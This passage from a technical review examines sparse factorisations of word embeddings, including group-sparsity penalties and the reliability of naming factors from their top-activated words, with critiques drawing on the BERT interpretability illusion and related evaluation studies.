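Spectral clustering can recover some of these misses because it uses indirect links. If another past-tense factor were active on "talked" and "wrote", it would score 0.5 with each of the two factors that share no word, which could bring all of them into one group. But indirect links can also join factors that have little in common. The training text did not distinguish capitals, so the word "china" activates factors for countries, Chinese places and crockery, which links them. Weighting by frequency strengthens links that depend on a single frequent word. Two factors that each have two words and share one score 0.5 if all the words are equally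 frequent, but 0.875 if the shared word is seven times as frequent as the others.

Zhang and colleagues call W a normalised covariance matrix, but their formula, unlike a covariance, does not subtract the averages. Broad factors can therefore score highly even when they are unrelated. Two unrelated factors that are each active at constant strength on 30 per cent of the running text will coincide on 9 per cent of it by chance and score 0.3. They would score 0.01 if each were active on 1 per cent, and their correlation would be zero in both cases. Some of the factors that Zhang and colleagues could not name are active on more than a tenth of the vocabulary, so they may rank among the q closest neighbours of many factors just because they are active so often.

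Zhang and colleagues show heat maps for the past-tense group and the singular group as evidence that the groups are coherent. Each row is a factor, each column is a word, and brightness indicates activation. Parallel bright bands run across a dark background, meaning that the factors in a group are often active on the same words. Because the groups were chosen for co-activation, the maps confirm that the clustering worked as designed on these two groups. They give less evidence about meaning, which has to be judged from the particular words that activate the factors, and there are no maps of randomly assembled groups for comparison. In three of their analogy experiments, the groups lowered the score, and Zhang and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the clustering had separated factors that belonged together.

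### A penalty on whole groups

A true group penalty replaces the charge λΣ|α| with

λ Σ_g ‖α_g‖₂,

where α_g is the list of activations in group g and ‖α_g‖₂ is its length. Instead of subtracting λ from each activation, the group penalty subtracts it from the length of the list and shrinks all the members in proportion. If the list is shorter than λ, they all become zero.

With two factors at right angles to each other and a threshold of 0.5, the penalties have these effects:

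| Before | Ordinary penalty | Group penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.2) | (2.5, 0) | (2.5, 0.17) |
| (0.4, 0.4) | (0, 0) | (0.05, 0.05) |
| (0.3, 0.3) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the top row, the ordinary penalty sets the weak activation to zero, but the group penalty preserves most of it because the other activation in its group is strong. So a group penalty makes fewer groups active without necessarily making the active groups sparse inside. The group penalty is also smaller for two factors from one group than for two from different groups. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty for activations of 1 and 1 is √2, or about 1.41, if they share a group and 2 if they do not.

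This penalty requires the groups to be defined in advance, whereas Zhang and colleagues derive theirs from the learned activations. The penalty would also change what co-activation can show, because applying it during training would partly cause any bright parallel bands in a heat map.

### Dimensions arranged in trees

Yogatama, Faruqui and colleagues (2015) built groups into the training of sparse word vectors before the word-factor preprint appeared. In *Learning Word Representations with Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, they wanted some dimensions to represent general properties of words and others finer distinctions, much as a dictionary of related meanings puts "professor" under "academic". They started from a large table of how strongly each word is associated with its neighbours in the text, rather than from finished word vectors. They used sparse coding to compress this table to 52 or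 520 dimensions, allowing activations of either sign.

They arranged the dimensions in trees of thirteen, each with one root, four branches below it and two leaves on each branch. Each dimension forms a group with all the dimensions below it, and the penalty is the sum of the groups' Euclidean norms. A leaf therefore belongs to three groups (its own, its branch's and the root's), while the root belongs to only one, so activity lower in the tree is penalized more.

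A parent with one child shows how this imposes an order. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 is applied first to the child alone and then to the pair. If the parent starts at 3 and the child at 0.2, the child drops to zero and the parent ends at 2.5. If the parent starts at 0.2 and the child at 3, the child falls to 2.5 and then both shrink, to about 0.16 and 2.0. A strong parent can be active without its child, but a strong child keeps even a weak parent active. Yogatama and colleagues expected this to push general information towards the roots, because all words share the same trees.

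They trained on 370 million words of English news and compared the trees with ordinary sparse coding and with PCA, which minimises the same error with no penalty. At 520 dimensions, the results were as follows:

| Task | Ordinary sparse coding | PCA | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity (correlation with human rankings) | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Grammatical analogies (% correct) | 22.0 | 40.7 | 48.0 |
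| Analogies about meaning (% correct) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 41.3 |
| Sentence completion (% correct) | 28.6 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (% correct) | 78.2 | 81.7 | 81.9 |

The trees did better than ordinary sparse coding on every task, including at 52 dimensions, and Yogatama and colleagues take this as support for a coarse-to-fine organisation. But the tree vectors were hardly sparse: 85 per cent of their entries were non-zero at 520 dimensions and 91 per cent at 52. Ordinary sparse coding produced sparser vectors, and they suggest that it deleted meaningful dimensions. On grammatical analogies, the trees beat ordinary sparse coding by 26 points, but PCA, which deletes nothing, beat it by about 19. A good part of the trees' advantage may therefore come from keeping more non-zero entries. Yogatama and colleagues did not tune λ, and running ordinary sparse coding with λ low enough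 to keep about as many non-zero entries as the trees would separate the two explanations. The trees' lead over PCA, 7 points on grammatical analogies and 12.5 on semantic ones, is better evidence for the tree structure.

There is little evidence on whether people can interpret the dimensions. In one tree for "animal", "horse" and "elephant", most of the activations that differed in sign were at the leaves, where word-specific information should be. Yogatama and colleagues report that other trees look similar, but they did not have people judge the dimensions.

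### Each word's change as a group

In Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), *Group-Sparse Matrix Factorization for Transfer Learning of Word Embeddings*, the groups contain no factors at all. The problem there is how to adapt word vectors from general text to a specialised field when there may be only a single article to learn from. Most words should mean what they usually mean, while a few take on a new sense, such as "object" in programming. So the penalty applies to the change in each word's vector,

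λ Σᵢ ‖uᵢ − pᵢ‖₂,

where pᵢ is the general vector of word i and uᵢ is the adapted one. All the coordinates of one word's change form a group. The cheapest solution leaves most words exactly where they were and lets a few move freely.

Unlike a penalty on separate coordinates, this penalty does not depend on the arbitrary axes of the word vectors, as long as both tables use the same axes.

Xu and colleagues prove error bounds for a simplified version of the method that factorises a table of word pairs. If s of the d words change and there is plenty of general text, their bound is proportional to s√(log d), while the bound for learning from the specialised text alone is proportional to d. With 10,000 words and 100 changes, that is about 300 against 10,000, though these figures leave out constants that a proper comparison needs. In a simulation with 20 words, two of which changed, the method's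 error was about 3 per cent of the error from using the new data alone and 7 per cent of that from keeping the old vectors. However, the simulated data had exactly the sparse pattern of change that the method assumes, which real text may not have.

For the test on real text they added the penalty to GloVe, which the proofs do not cover, and adapted its vectors to each of 37 Wikipedia articles on finance, mathematics, computing and politics. They then picked out the 10 per cent of words that had moved furthest. A pick counted as correct if Wiktionary listed a sense of the word in that field. The comparison was with Mittens, an earlier method that penalises the squared length of each change and so tends to move many words a little. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of picks that are correct with the share of correct words found:

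| Field | Group penalty | Mittens | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.228 | 0.191 | 0.138 |
| Mathematics | 0.255 | 0.217 | 0.154 |
| Computing | 0.261 | 0.195 | 0.144 |
| Politics | 0.185 | 0.154 | 0.063 |

Both methods pull the vectors towards the same starting point, so the margin of three to seven points is a fairly direct estimate of what the group penalty adds. But the absolute scores are low, and the task is looser than finding new senses. For the article on prime numbers, the words that moved most include "prime" and "natural", which have special senses in mathematics, but also "theorem" and "integers", which have almost no other sense. The method seems to pick up what an article is about as well as which of its words have changed meaning. Xu and colleagues also used the vectors to classify short statements about eligibility for clinical trials, 50 at a time, and got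 a higher average F1 score than with any alternative they tried.

### An image and its caption

More recent work applies group penalties to sparse autoencoders for models that handle images or sound along with text. CLIP, for example, maps pictures and captions to vectors in one shared space, so that a photograph of a dog ends up near the words "a photo of a dog". Researchers have often found that sparse autoencoders trained on such vectors learn split dictionaries, in which most factors are active only on pictures or only on text, rather than shared factors such as a "dog" factor that is active on both.

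Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, train on matched pairs and add the penalty

λ Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²),

where zᵢ is the activation of factor i on the picture and wᵢ its activation on the caption. Each group contains one factor's two activations. If picture and caption both activate the dog factor at 1, the charge is 1.41 times λ. If they activate separate factors for dog pictures and dog text, it is 2 times λ. Sharing is therefore cheaper, although the penalty contains no information about dogs.

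Kaushik and colleagues also prove that if the vectors of each pair are similar enough, then for any split dictionary there is another in which the two activation lists of every pair overlap. The vectors themselves therefore do not force a split. However, the dictionary in the theorem has as many additional factors as there are pairs, so it is no more practical than a dictionary with one factor for each word.

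Their full method has another component. During training, the program hides the same random selection of factors from the picture and from the caption, then keeps the 32 largest activations of each among the rest. Because they report results with and without this masking, one can see how much the group penalty achieves alone. The measure is zero-shot accuracy, where a program labels a picture or a recording by finding the label whose activations match best, with no training on labelled examples:

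| Test | Standard autoencoder | With group penalty | With penalty and masking | Original vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (pictures, 10 classes) | 65.7% | 80.8% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (pictures, 100 classes) | 41.8% | 52.6% | 55.4% | 68.7% |
| ImageNet (pictures) | 30.3% | 35.4% | 37.3% | 68.6% |
| GTZAN (musical genres) | 37.6% | 70.5% | 67.2% | 71.0% |
| NSynth (instruments) | 26.5% | 30.3% | 35.4% | 33.9% |

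On pictures, most of the improvement appears when the group penalty is added. On music, masking helps with instruments but lowers results on genres by about three points. The group-penalty model also subtracts a separate learned offset from each kind of input. The standard formula uses one offset for both, so if the baseline followed it, the separate offsets may account for some of the improvement.

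Kaushik and colleagues use these tests only to measure how closely the activations of matching inputs agree. They do not propose replacing the original vectors with the activations, and the ImageNet results would not support that use. The penalty also reduced the number of factors that were never active. When they used a different model to judge similarity, more factors were active on pictures and captions with related content. This is firmer evidence about meaning than co-activation alone, because a factor active on arbitrary pictures and captions would score poorly.

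### Regions of a picture

*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) groups parts of a single picture. A vision-language model cuts a picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each. Liao and colleagues noticed that a factor for a park bench might also be active on patches of grass. They therefore cluster the patches into regions based on how close the patches are to one another and how much weight the model gives one patch when processing another.

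Two penalties then act on the regions. The group penalty encourages patches in one region to use the same few factors. Because it counts a factor as simply on or off in each patch, one factor active on four patches of a region costs √4 = 2, while four different factors active on one patch each cost 4. An additional penalty, for exclusive sparsity, discourages a factor from being active in several regions. Liao and colleagues tested the two separately. The scores below measure overlap, where 1 would be perfect:

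| Penalties | Overlap of a factor's patches with a region | Agreement among patches of one region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The group penalty alone changed little. Exclusive sparsity made factors match regions better but made patches within a region agree much less, and adding the group penalty recovered only part of that loss. The scoring favours the new method, because its regions come from the same clustering procedure that defined the training penalties.

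Liao and colleagues then had language models summarise what each factor responds to in pictures and in text. Among factors active on both, the method raised the share with consistent summaries at all four layers they examined, for instance from 32.7 to 36.6 per cent at layer 10. But far fewer factors were active on both. At layer 10, their share of all the factors that could be summarised fell from 77.0 to 48.2 per cent. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of summarisable factors with a consistent meaning across pictures and text, which fell from about 25 to 18 per cent at that layer. This share also fell at layers 15 and 20, and rose only at layer 5, from 22.7 to 24.3 per cent.

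### Structure without named groups

Some methods called "structured" do not use groups. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) propose a structured sparse autoencoder for language models because they expect concepts to depend on one another, so sparsity alone may not separate them well. They write the activations as a sum of two tables, S and R. One penalty makes S sparse. The penalty on R is the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how strongly each independent pattern contributes to R. This penalty is small when a few patterns shared by many factors account for all of R.

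A nuclear norm penalty favors co-activation without anyone assigning factors to groups. Suppose two factors are each active at 1 on four words. If they are the same four words, one pattern describes both factors and the nuclear norm is √8, or about 2.83. If the factors are active on different words, the table needs two patterns and the norm is 4. An ordinary penalty would be 8 in both cases. The nuclear norm penalty can accommodate a "country" factor that regularly accompanies factors for particular countries, without having to treat them as near-synonyms.

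Liu and colleagues compared this design with three other sparse autoencoders on three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. They used 27 concepts, each with pairs of texts that differ only in that concept. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier on the model's vectors, then found the factor whose activation correlated best with the classifier's output. The structured design had the highest average correlation and the lowest reconstruction error, but none of the four reached a correlation of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Even these figures may overstate how well the factors match the concepts, because choosing the best match among all the factors raises the correlation when some fit a small set of texts by chance.

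## Naming a factor from its top-activated words

A finished factor is a column of 300 numbers with no name. To name one, Zhang and colleagues list the words with the largest activations on it and look for what they have in common. The list for factor 59 starts with "hospital", "medical", "physician", "physicians", "nurse" and "doctor", so they call the factor "medical".

The namer reads only the top words that together contribute 20 per cent of the factor's total weighted activation, usually 200 words at most. To get this total, the program multiplies each word's activation by the word's frequency in the corpus and adds up the products over the whole vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues include frequency because they expect words that are both strongly active and common to represent a factor best.

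An invented factor shows how this works:

| Word | Activation | Occurrences per million words | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| blizzard | 3.0 | 2 | 6 |
| thunderstorm | 2.8 | 5 | 14 |
| snow | 2.5 | 32 | 80 |
| rain | 2.0 | 50 | 100 |
| cloud | 1.5 | 20 | 30 |
| wind | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| hot | 0.8 | 150 | 120 |
| day | 0.2 | 1,000 | 200 |
| all other words, each weakly active | | | 350 |

The products add up to 1,000, so the namer reads words whose products total 200. The four words with the highest activations, "blizzard", "thunderstorm", "snow" and "rain", total exactly 200, and "weather" would be a natural name. If the program ranked words by product instead, "day" would reach 200 by itself and the namer would see no other words.

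The description of the rule fits either ranking, but the published lists suggest that the first was used. On the "superlative" factor, "funniest" comes second, "most" 21st and "best" 40th, although "most" and "best" are far more common than "funniest". Rare words such as "catchiest" would hardly appear if the program had picked words by the product. Frequency therefore seems to determine only where the list stops.

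### Good fits and awkward members

Zhang and colleagues give the top words of twelve factors, and full lists for three of those and one other factor. The table shows some of the words that suggest each name and some that fit it less easily.

| Name | Typical top words | Awkward members |
|---|---|---|
| medical | hospital, physician, nurse, clinic | care |
| superlative | strongest, funniest, largest, wettest | none |
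| national | croatian, american, lithuanian, norwegian | european, hispanic, muslim, jewish |
| female | her, queen, herself, she, actress | feminism |
| bedding | mattress, pillow, bed, futon | queen, ottoman, simmons |
| mobile and IT | ipad, iphone, ios, itunes | steve, armband, barnes, usd |
| ideology | nationalism, liberalism, socialism | promoted, slavery, monogamy |

The "superlative" factor is the clearest example. Its full list has about 70 words, all superlatives, including "most" and "worst", which don't end in "-est". The vectors come from GloVe, which ignores how words are spelled, so the factor cannot be based on spelling. Zhang and colleagues remark that naming is less subjective when a factor is grammatical, and this list supports them because anyone can check whether a word is a superlative.

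The "national" list has 80 words, including several that aren't strictly nationalities: "european", "african", "hispanic", "flemish", "muslim" (77th) and "jewish" (last). These fit a broader name, such as "adjectives for peoples". If the list is ordered by activation, its last words may hint at what the words below the cutoff are like. The same ordering would mean that "spanish" and "canadian", which are missing from the list, are weaker on this factor than "jewish", which would be surprising under either name. A near-duplicate factor may be active on them instead.

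Some of the odd members of "mobile and IT" are easy to explain. "Steve" is presumably Steve Jobs, "barnes" belongs to Barnes & Noble, the bookseller behind the Nook e-reader, and people carry phones in an armband when they go running. These words turn up in articles about mobile technology but don't name the technology itself, as one should expect from vectors computed from neighbouring words. The name also doesn't reflect that seven of the first ten words are Apple or its products and services. "Apple and its rivals" would fit about as well and would explain why "garageband" and "powerbook" are there.

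Zhang and colleagues classify the "ideology" factor as grammatical, presumably because most of its words end in "-ism". But the list also includes "democracy", "patriarchy" and "morality", and it leaves out "tourism", "journalism" and "criticism", so a name that refers to doctrines and social orders fits better. "Promoted" fits neither interpretation, though it may be on the list because people promote ideologies.

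### Factors without a name

Fewer than a tenth of the factors have no name. These include factors that collect rare or common words and factors that are weakly active on more than a tenth of the vocabulary. Uneven sampling in training may not explain all the unnamed factors, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that some have a meaning that a more patient reader would find.

Later work on language models gives this suspicion some support. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025) studied sparse autoencoder factors that are active on more than a tenth of the words and word pieces in a text. They deleted the directions of these dense factors from the vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. Almost no dense factors appeared, but many more did when they instead deleted an equal number of sparser factors.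 The dense factors therefore reflect something in the model's vectors rather than an accident of the autoencoder's training. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, others track the part of speech, and one pair affects how uncertain the model is about the next word.

Sun and colleagues discovered these functions by correlating activations with position in the text, or by deleting a direction and observing how the model's output changed. A list of top examples would not have revealed them. The parallel with word factors is limited, because a GloVe vector has no position in a sentence and produces no output. A factor that is weakly active on thousands of words more likely reflects part of speech or word frequency.

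### Is a factor just a word?

If factors merely copied word vectors, the one named "medical" might be nothing more than the vector for "physician". Zhang and colleagues checked this for the twelve factors in their main list by finding the word closest to each one:

| Factor | Closest word | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| mobile and IT | ipad | 0.80 |
| fruit | peaches | 0.80 |
| Chinese | jiangsu | 0.78 |
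| country | venezuela | 0.77 |
| medical | physician | 0.75 |
| national | estonian | 0.73 |
| bedding | mattress | 0.73 |
| superlative | meanest | 0.71 |
| female | dowager | 0.56 |

The other three factors fall between 0.72 and 0.76. The figures are probably cosines, in which case 0.80 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees and 0.56 to 56 degrees, so none of the twelve factors is a copy of a word. However, these twelve have clear names, and the published comparison does not cover the other 988. A factor that copies a word would most likely be one with a narrow word list.

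The closest words would make poor names. Few readers would guess "superlative" from "meanest", or "country" from "venezuela". "Dowager", a widow with a title, is the strangest of them, but it suggests that the name "female" may be incomplete. The factor's top words include "queen", "princess", "goddess" and "maiden", and "empress" ranks ninth, ahead of "woman" at eleventh. Perhaps the factor combines being female with the language of courts and old stories.

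### From a shared theme to a meaning

Naming a factor "medicine" because its top words are all medical assumes that the unread words fit the name too. By the rule's measure, the unread words hold 80 per cent of the factor's weighted activation. In the invented example, the four words the namer reads would support "precipitation" just as well as "weather", and only "cloud", "wind" and "hot" further down the list favour "weather".

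Naming a factor from its top-activated words also assumes that words which fit the name activate the factor. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a small example to show why a list of top items can't establish this. An imagined unit in an image-recognition network is tested on six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and is active on the dogs and the cat. Both "pet" and "animal" fit all three active pictures. To tell the two names apart, one has to check all the pictures that fit each name. Every pet activates the unit, but only half of the animals do.

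Zhang and colleagues' "Chinese" factor poses the same problem. Its published top words are all places in China, such as Fujian, Zhejiang and Shanghai, so the name "places in Asia" also fits them all. Ruling that name out requires the activations of "tokyo" and "seoul", which the list doesn't include. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) makes the related point that a factor in a sparse autoencoder for a language model may look coherent on its top examples and still fail to activate when the same thing is said in other words.

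The namer also chooses the name after seeing the words, and can widen or narrow it until it fits nearly all of them, as with "adjectives for peoples" for the "national" list. This is harmless if the name must then pass a test on other words. Without that test, a good fit mostly shows that the namer was skilled at finding a name to suit the list.

Zhang and colleagues also charted the activations of a few factors on selected words. The "female" factor was zero on all the male words and high on the female ones. The "profession" factor was at or near zero on "entertain", "poem" and "law", and clearly active on "entertainer", "poet" and "lawyer". These charts are better evidence than the lists of top-activated words because they include words that ought not to activate the factor. But Zhang and colleagues chose the words themselves, and a "person" factor could also produce the pattern seen on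 pairs such as "poem" and "poet".

### The interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that names based on top examples could change completely depending on which text the examples came from. BERT is a Google language model that turns a sentence into a vector. In the version they used, the vector has 768 numbers, which they call neurons. To interpret a neuron, they ranked the sentences of a corpus by its value and read the top ten.

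In the same model, the top sentences for neuron 221 had a different theme in each of three datasets. In a set of questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they were about dated events, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940 and a stadium plan announced in June 2006. In a sample of novels, the three published examples all describe somebody taking an object out of a pocket or a case. Someone who saw only one of these lists would have had good reason to name the neuron confidently.

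To see how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used about 625,000 sentences from four corpora and had two readers look for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences. Some sets contained sentences that strongly activated a neuron, others contained sentences that ranked highest along a random direction in the same space, and others contained random sentences. The readers knew which corpus each set came from but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

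| Source of the ten sentences | Both readers saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Randomly chosen sentences rarely shared a pattern, so the patterns in top-ranked sentences are real. But the top-ranked sentences for a random direction shared a pattern as often as those for a neuron did. A readable list is therefore no evidence that the direction has any particular meaning in the model. Across the four corpora, a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

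Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, the corpora occupy different regions of the space, so the sentences furthest along a direction in one corpus may be far from those in another. Second, neighbouring sentences within a region resemble each other, so whichever cluster lies furthest out will have a theme. Third, readers differ in how many patterns they see. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another found 40 patterns in 25.

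They object to using the top ten sentences to find meaningful directions, because a sentence usually involves several concepts and its theme may not be the one the direction encodes. They do not conclude that such directions are absent. For 1.9 per cent of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more frequent or steadily rarer in all four corpora as the neuron's value rose. By chance, that would happen for 1.7 per cent of pairs in a single corpus and almost never in all four.

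Word factors are less exposed to this problem in some ways. A vocabulary is a fixed list, so the program can rank every word in it, whereas any corpus contains only a small fraction of the possible sentences. A typical factor is also zero for most words, while a BERT neuron has some value for every sentence. But the second cause applies strongly to word vectors, because embedding methods are designed to put similar words close together. Any factor that points at a dense cluster will have a coherent list of top words, whether it stands for the cluster's theme, part of that theme, or something the cluster shares with words further down the ranking.

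### Reading further down and testing on other words

An obvious remedy is to read words from the whole range of activation. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) show how to do the equivalent for image networks in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They ask raters whether a name fits each picture and measure how well the answers correlate with the neuron's activation over all the pictures, not just the top ones. Having three people judge every picture for one neuron and one name would cost about $600. To reduce the number of judgements, they mostly show pictures that strongly activate the neuron and that another model expects the name to fit, then reweight the results to correct for this selection. Together with a better way of combining ratings, this lowered the estimated cost of the whole study from $108,000 to $720.

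The raters were wrong about 13 per cent of the time. If 10 words out of 1,000 were medical, raters with this error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them as medical and wrongly mark about 129 of the other 990, so most of the words they marked would not be medical. Reading only the top-activated words largely avoids this problem because most of them do fit, which may be one reason the practice is so common.

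Another remedy is to hold out some words, choose the name without them and then test whether it predicts their activations. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng recommend this separation for any test of a name. For word factors, this only requires splitting the vocabulary, but a random split is not enough. Somebody who had named neuron 221 from half of the Quora questions would have found that it responds to songs in the other half too. The test words have to differ in kind from those that suggested the name. For "mobile and IT", one could try words for mobile technology from another decade, or Apple words unrelated to phones.

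*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses variety in this way to answer Bolukbasi and colleagues. It takes its top examples from the Pile, a collection of many smaller text sets. Each list of examples draws on at least two of those sets, so a pattern that runs through the list is less likely to be a quirk of one source. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest values in only one kind of text.

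### Names fixed in advance

The remaining approach chooses the names first. In *Word Equations*, Templeton (2020) argues that a person interpreting a dimension by hand may miss subtle behaviour, and builds a dictionary whose factors are themselves words. The program starts from the 30,000 most frequent words in a set of fastText vectors, keeps about 11,000 lower-case nouns, verbs and adjectives, and selects 3,000 that are close to many other words but different from each other. It never adjusts these vectors to improve the fit, so each factor is still the vector of the word that names it.

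In early trials, every word-factor carried some grammar as well as meaning. Templeton therefore adds eleven grammatical vectors, such as the average of all nouns and the average difference between singular and plural in about 50 pairs. The program makes these vectors perpendicular to one another and removes them from the 3,000 word vectors. It then measures how much of each grammatical vector a word contains and applies sparse coding to the rest. Amounts can be negative. The result for "carbon" is 0.79 of "nitrogen", 0.30 of "fossil", 0.13 of "wood", 0.11 of "global" and smaller amounts of "atoms", "greenhouse" and others.

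Anyone can read this without a naming step, but the names don't always mean what they appear to. The same equation gives "carbon" −0.21 of "noun", although carbon is a noun. This may be because "noun" is no longer the plain average of nouns after the program makes it perpendicular to other grammatical vectors. Templeton met a similar problem in a program that classifies film reviews, where "shall" was one of the factors that counted towards a positive review. Templeton had to read the factor's top words, which were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", to conclude that it represents a formal, old-fashioned tone.

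Templeton tested the factors by showing people four of a factor's top words and one intruder. Participants picked out the intruder 80 per cent of the time, or 84 per cent when they also saw the factor's name. The score was 77 per cent for Faruqui and colleagues' learned factors and 31 per cent for the raw dimensions of fastText, where guessing would score 20. The significant advantage over the learned factors is the difference between 84 and 77 per cent, which compares people who saw a name with people who didn't. The low score for raw dimensions is reassuring because it means that arbitrary axes of word vectors produce coherent lists much less readily than random directions in BERT did.

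Making the vectors sparse reduces their accuracy. On a standard set of analogies, the fastText vectors score 88 per cent. Templeton's vectors score 50 per cent with an average of 127 non-zero amounts per word, and 20 per cent with only 20, which makes the equations much shorter. Faruqui and colleagues' vectors score 65 per cent with an average of 136. Simple classifiers lose less accuracy, and on film reviews both versions did slightly better than the original vectors.

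*The POLAR Framework* (Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of opposites instead of single words. The idea comes from a 1950s psychological questionnaire in which people rate a concept such as "love" on seven-step scales between two opposites. For each of 1,468 pairs, such as "hot" and "cold", the method subtracts one word's vector from the other's to get a direction. It then expresses every word as a combination of these directions, so "Alaska" should lie well towards "cold".

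With 1,468 directions in 300 dimensions, infinitely many combinations give the same vector. The program picks the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which spreads a word's meaning over many pairs. If the list contained the same pair twice, each copy would get half the coefficient. A word's position on "hot–cold" therefore depends on which other pairs are in the list, and it may be unusually low only because the list also includes "warm–cool".

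Mathew and colleagues had three people judge 100 random words. For each word, the judges saw ten pairs and chose the five that described it best. Five of the ten were the pairs on which the word had its largest values, and the other five were drawn at random from the bottom half. The pair that most judges chose was among the program's five in 88 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent by chance. The top two choices were both among them in 67 per cent of cases, against 22 per cent by chance. All five matched in only 9 per cent, but the judges themselves agreed on an average of just 2.4 pairs out of five. The test shows that the largest values usually belong to relevant pairs. It doesn't check whether the word is on the correct side, so "Alaska" would pass even if the program had put it at the hot end.

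POLAR loses much less accuracy than Word Equations. The GloVe vectors' accuracy on analogies fell from 75.1 to 72.7 per cent, and their results improved on seven of nine comparisons with human ratings of word similarity. But every word has 1,468 values, nearly all of them non-zero, and a reader sees only the top few, some of which are hard to explain. For "unlock", the judges preferred "fee–freebie" and "power–weakness", while POLAR's top five included "foolish–intelligent", "curve–square" and "mobile–stationary". The last may come from articles about unlocking phones.

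Mathew and colleagues also point out that the results depend on choosing relevant pairs. "Bedding" and "medical" have no opposites, so they don't fit naturally in a list of opposites, and a program restricted to such a list could not have discovered that the vectors contain factors like these. Word Equations can represent a mattress, but only through the closest words among its 3,000.

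## Whether factors are word senses

Zhang and colleagues find four major factors in the vector for "apple", which they name "technology", "fruit", "dessert" and "organism", and they describe the result as separating the word's senses. Most people would say that "apple" has two meanings, a fruit and a technology company. The "fruit", "dessert" and "organism" factors all concern the same fruit, and they seem to reflect the settings in which people write about it, such as markets, cooking and botany.

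A factor need not correspond to one of a word's dictionary definitions. It may capture a subject area where the word appears, such as cooking, or a grammatical form, such as the past tense. It may also reflect the particular texts in the corpus or the way the algorithm handles words. One factor can reflect several of these at once. Its list of top words may look much the same in each case, but the explanations lead to different predictions about other words.

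### Some words taken apart

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, which shares two authors with the word-factor preprint, breaks "apple" down into 0.22 "mobile and IT" (presumably the "technology" factor), 0.16 "fruit", 0.11 "organism", 0.09 "dessert" and 0.42 other factors, which it doesn't name. These numbers add up to 1, so they are probably shares of the total activation. Fruit, organism and dessert together come to 0.36, so the fruit sense has a larger share than the company sense.

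You can't tell how many senses a word has by counting its factors, because unambiguous words, such as the names of most countries, also have several factors.

"China" is a better example of separated senses. Without capital letters, the country and the porcelain share one vector. The porcelain sense appears in the "ware" factor, whose top words include "pottery", "porcelain", "teapot" and "saucer". They also include "glass" and "earthenware", which are not china, so the factor represents crockery in general. It picks out one sense of "china" only because people who write about crockery seldom use the word to mean the country. Training on text that keeps its capitals would test this, since "China" should then lose the "ware" factor while "china" keeps it.

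"Won" has factors for matches, awards, sports and the past tense. As with the superlatives, spelling can't explain the past-tense factor, so it must come from the words that appear around "won". "Won" means much the same thing whether the subject is matches, awards or sports. The South Korean currency is a different meaning, but it is not among the four factors that Zhang and colleagues mention. It could be one of the smaller factors that their chart combines as "others". They also find "size" and "comparative" factors in "big". But the comparative is "bigger", so that factor may stand for adjectives that allow comparison, or its name may be slightly wrong.

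They were surprised to find that one factor of "so" has German top words: "doch", "aber", "voll", "schön" and "ich". They suggest that the training text included some German, in which "so" is also a word. If they are right, the factor results from what was in the corpus, and it also marks a second word with the same spelling. "Die", "war" and "hat" are common German words too, so the factor should also be active for them, but not for "thus".

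Their fastText vectors show an effect of the algorithm. In these vectors, "sing" has an abnormally high activation on a factor called "present tense", which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the letters "ing". With fastText's usual settings, "sing" shares three letter sequences with "walking" (`ing`, `ng>` and `ing>`). The factor's name is confusing because "sing" is a present-tense form, whereas the factor presumably stands for forms such as "walking" and "dancing". The explanation implies that "king", "thing" and "spring" should also be too active on the factor, but they report only "sing". The fastText vectors were also trained on a different mixture of texts than the others, although it is hard to see how the texts alone could have this effect.

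### King-size beds

In one direct comparison between corpora, Zhang and colleagues found that "king" has a significant "bedding" factor in GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl, but not in those trained only on Wikipedia. They say the two sets of vectors differ only in their training data. They reason that "king" often describes the size of beds and bedclothes, but much less often in Wikipedia than on the web at large.

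To check this, they took the 100 top-activated words of each of two factors, "royal" and "bedding", and counted how often "king" occurs near those words in Wikipedia. The average count was more than 30 times higher for the royal words.

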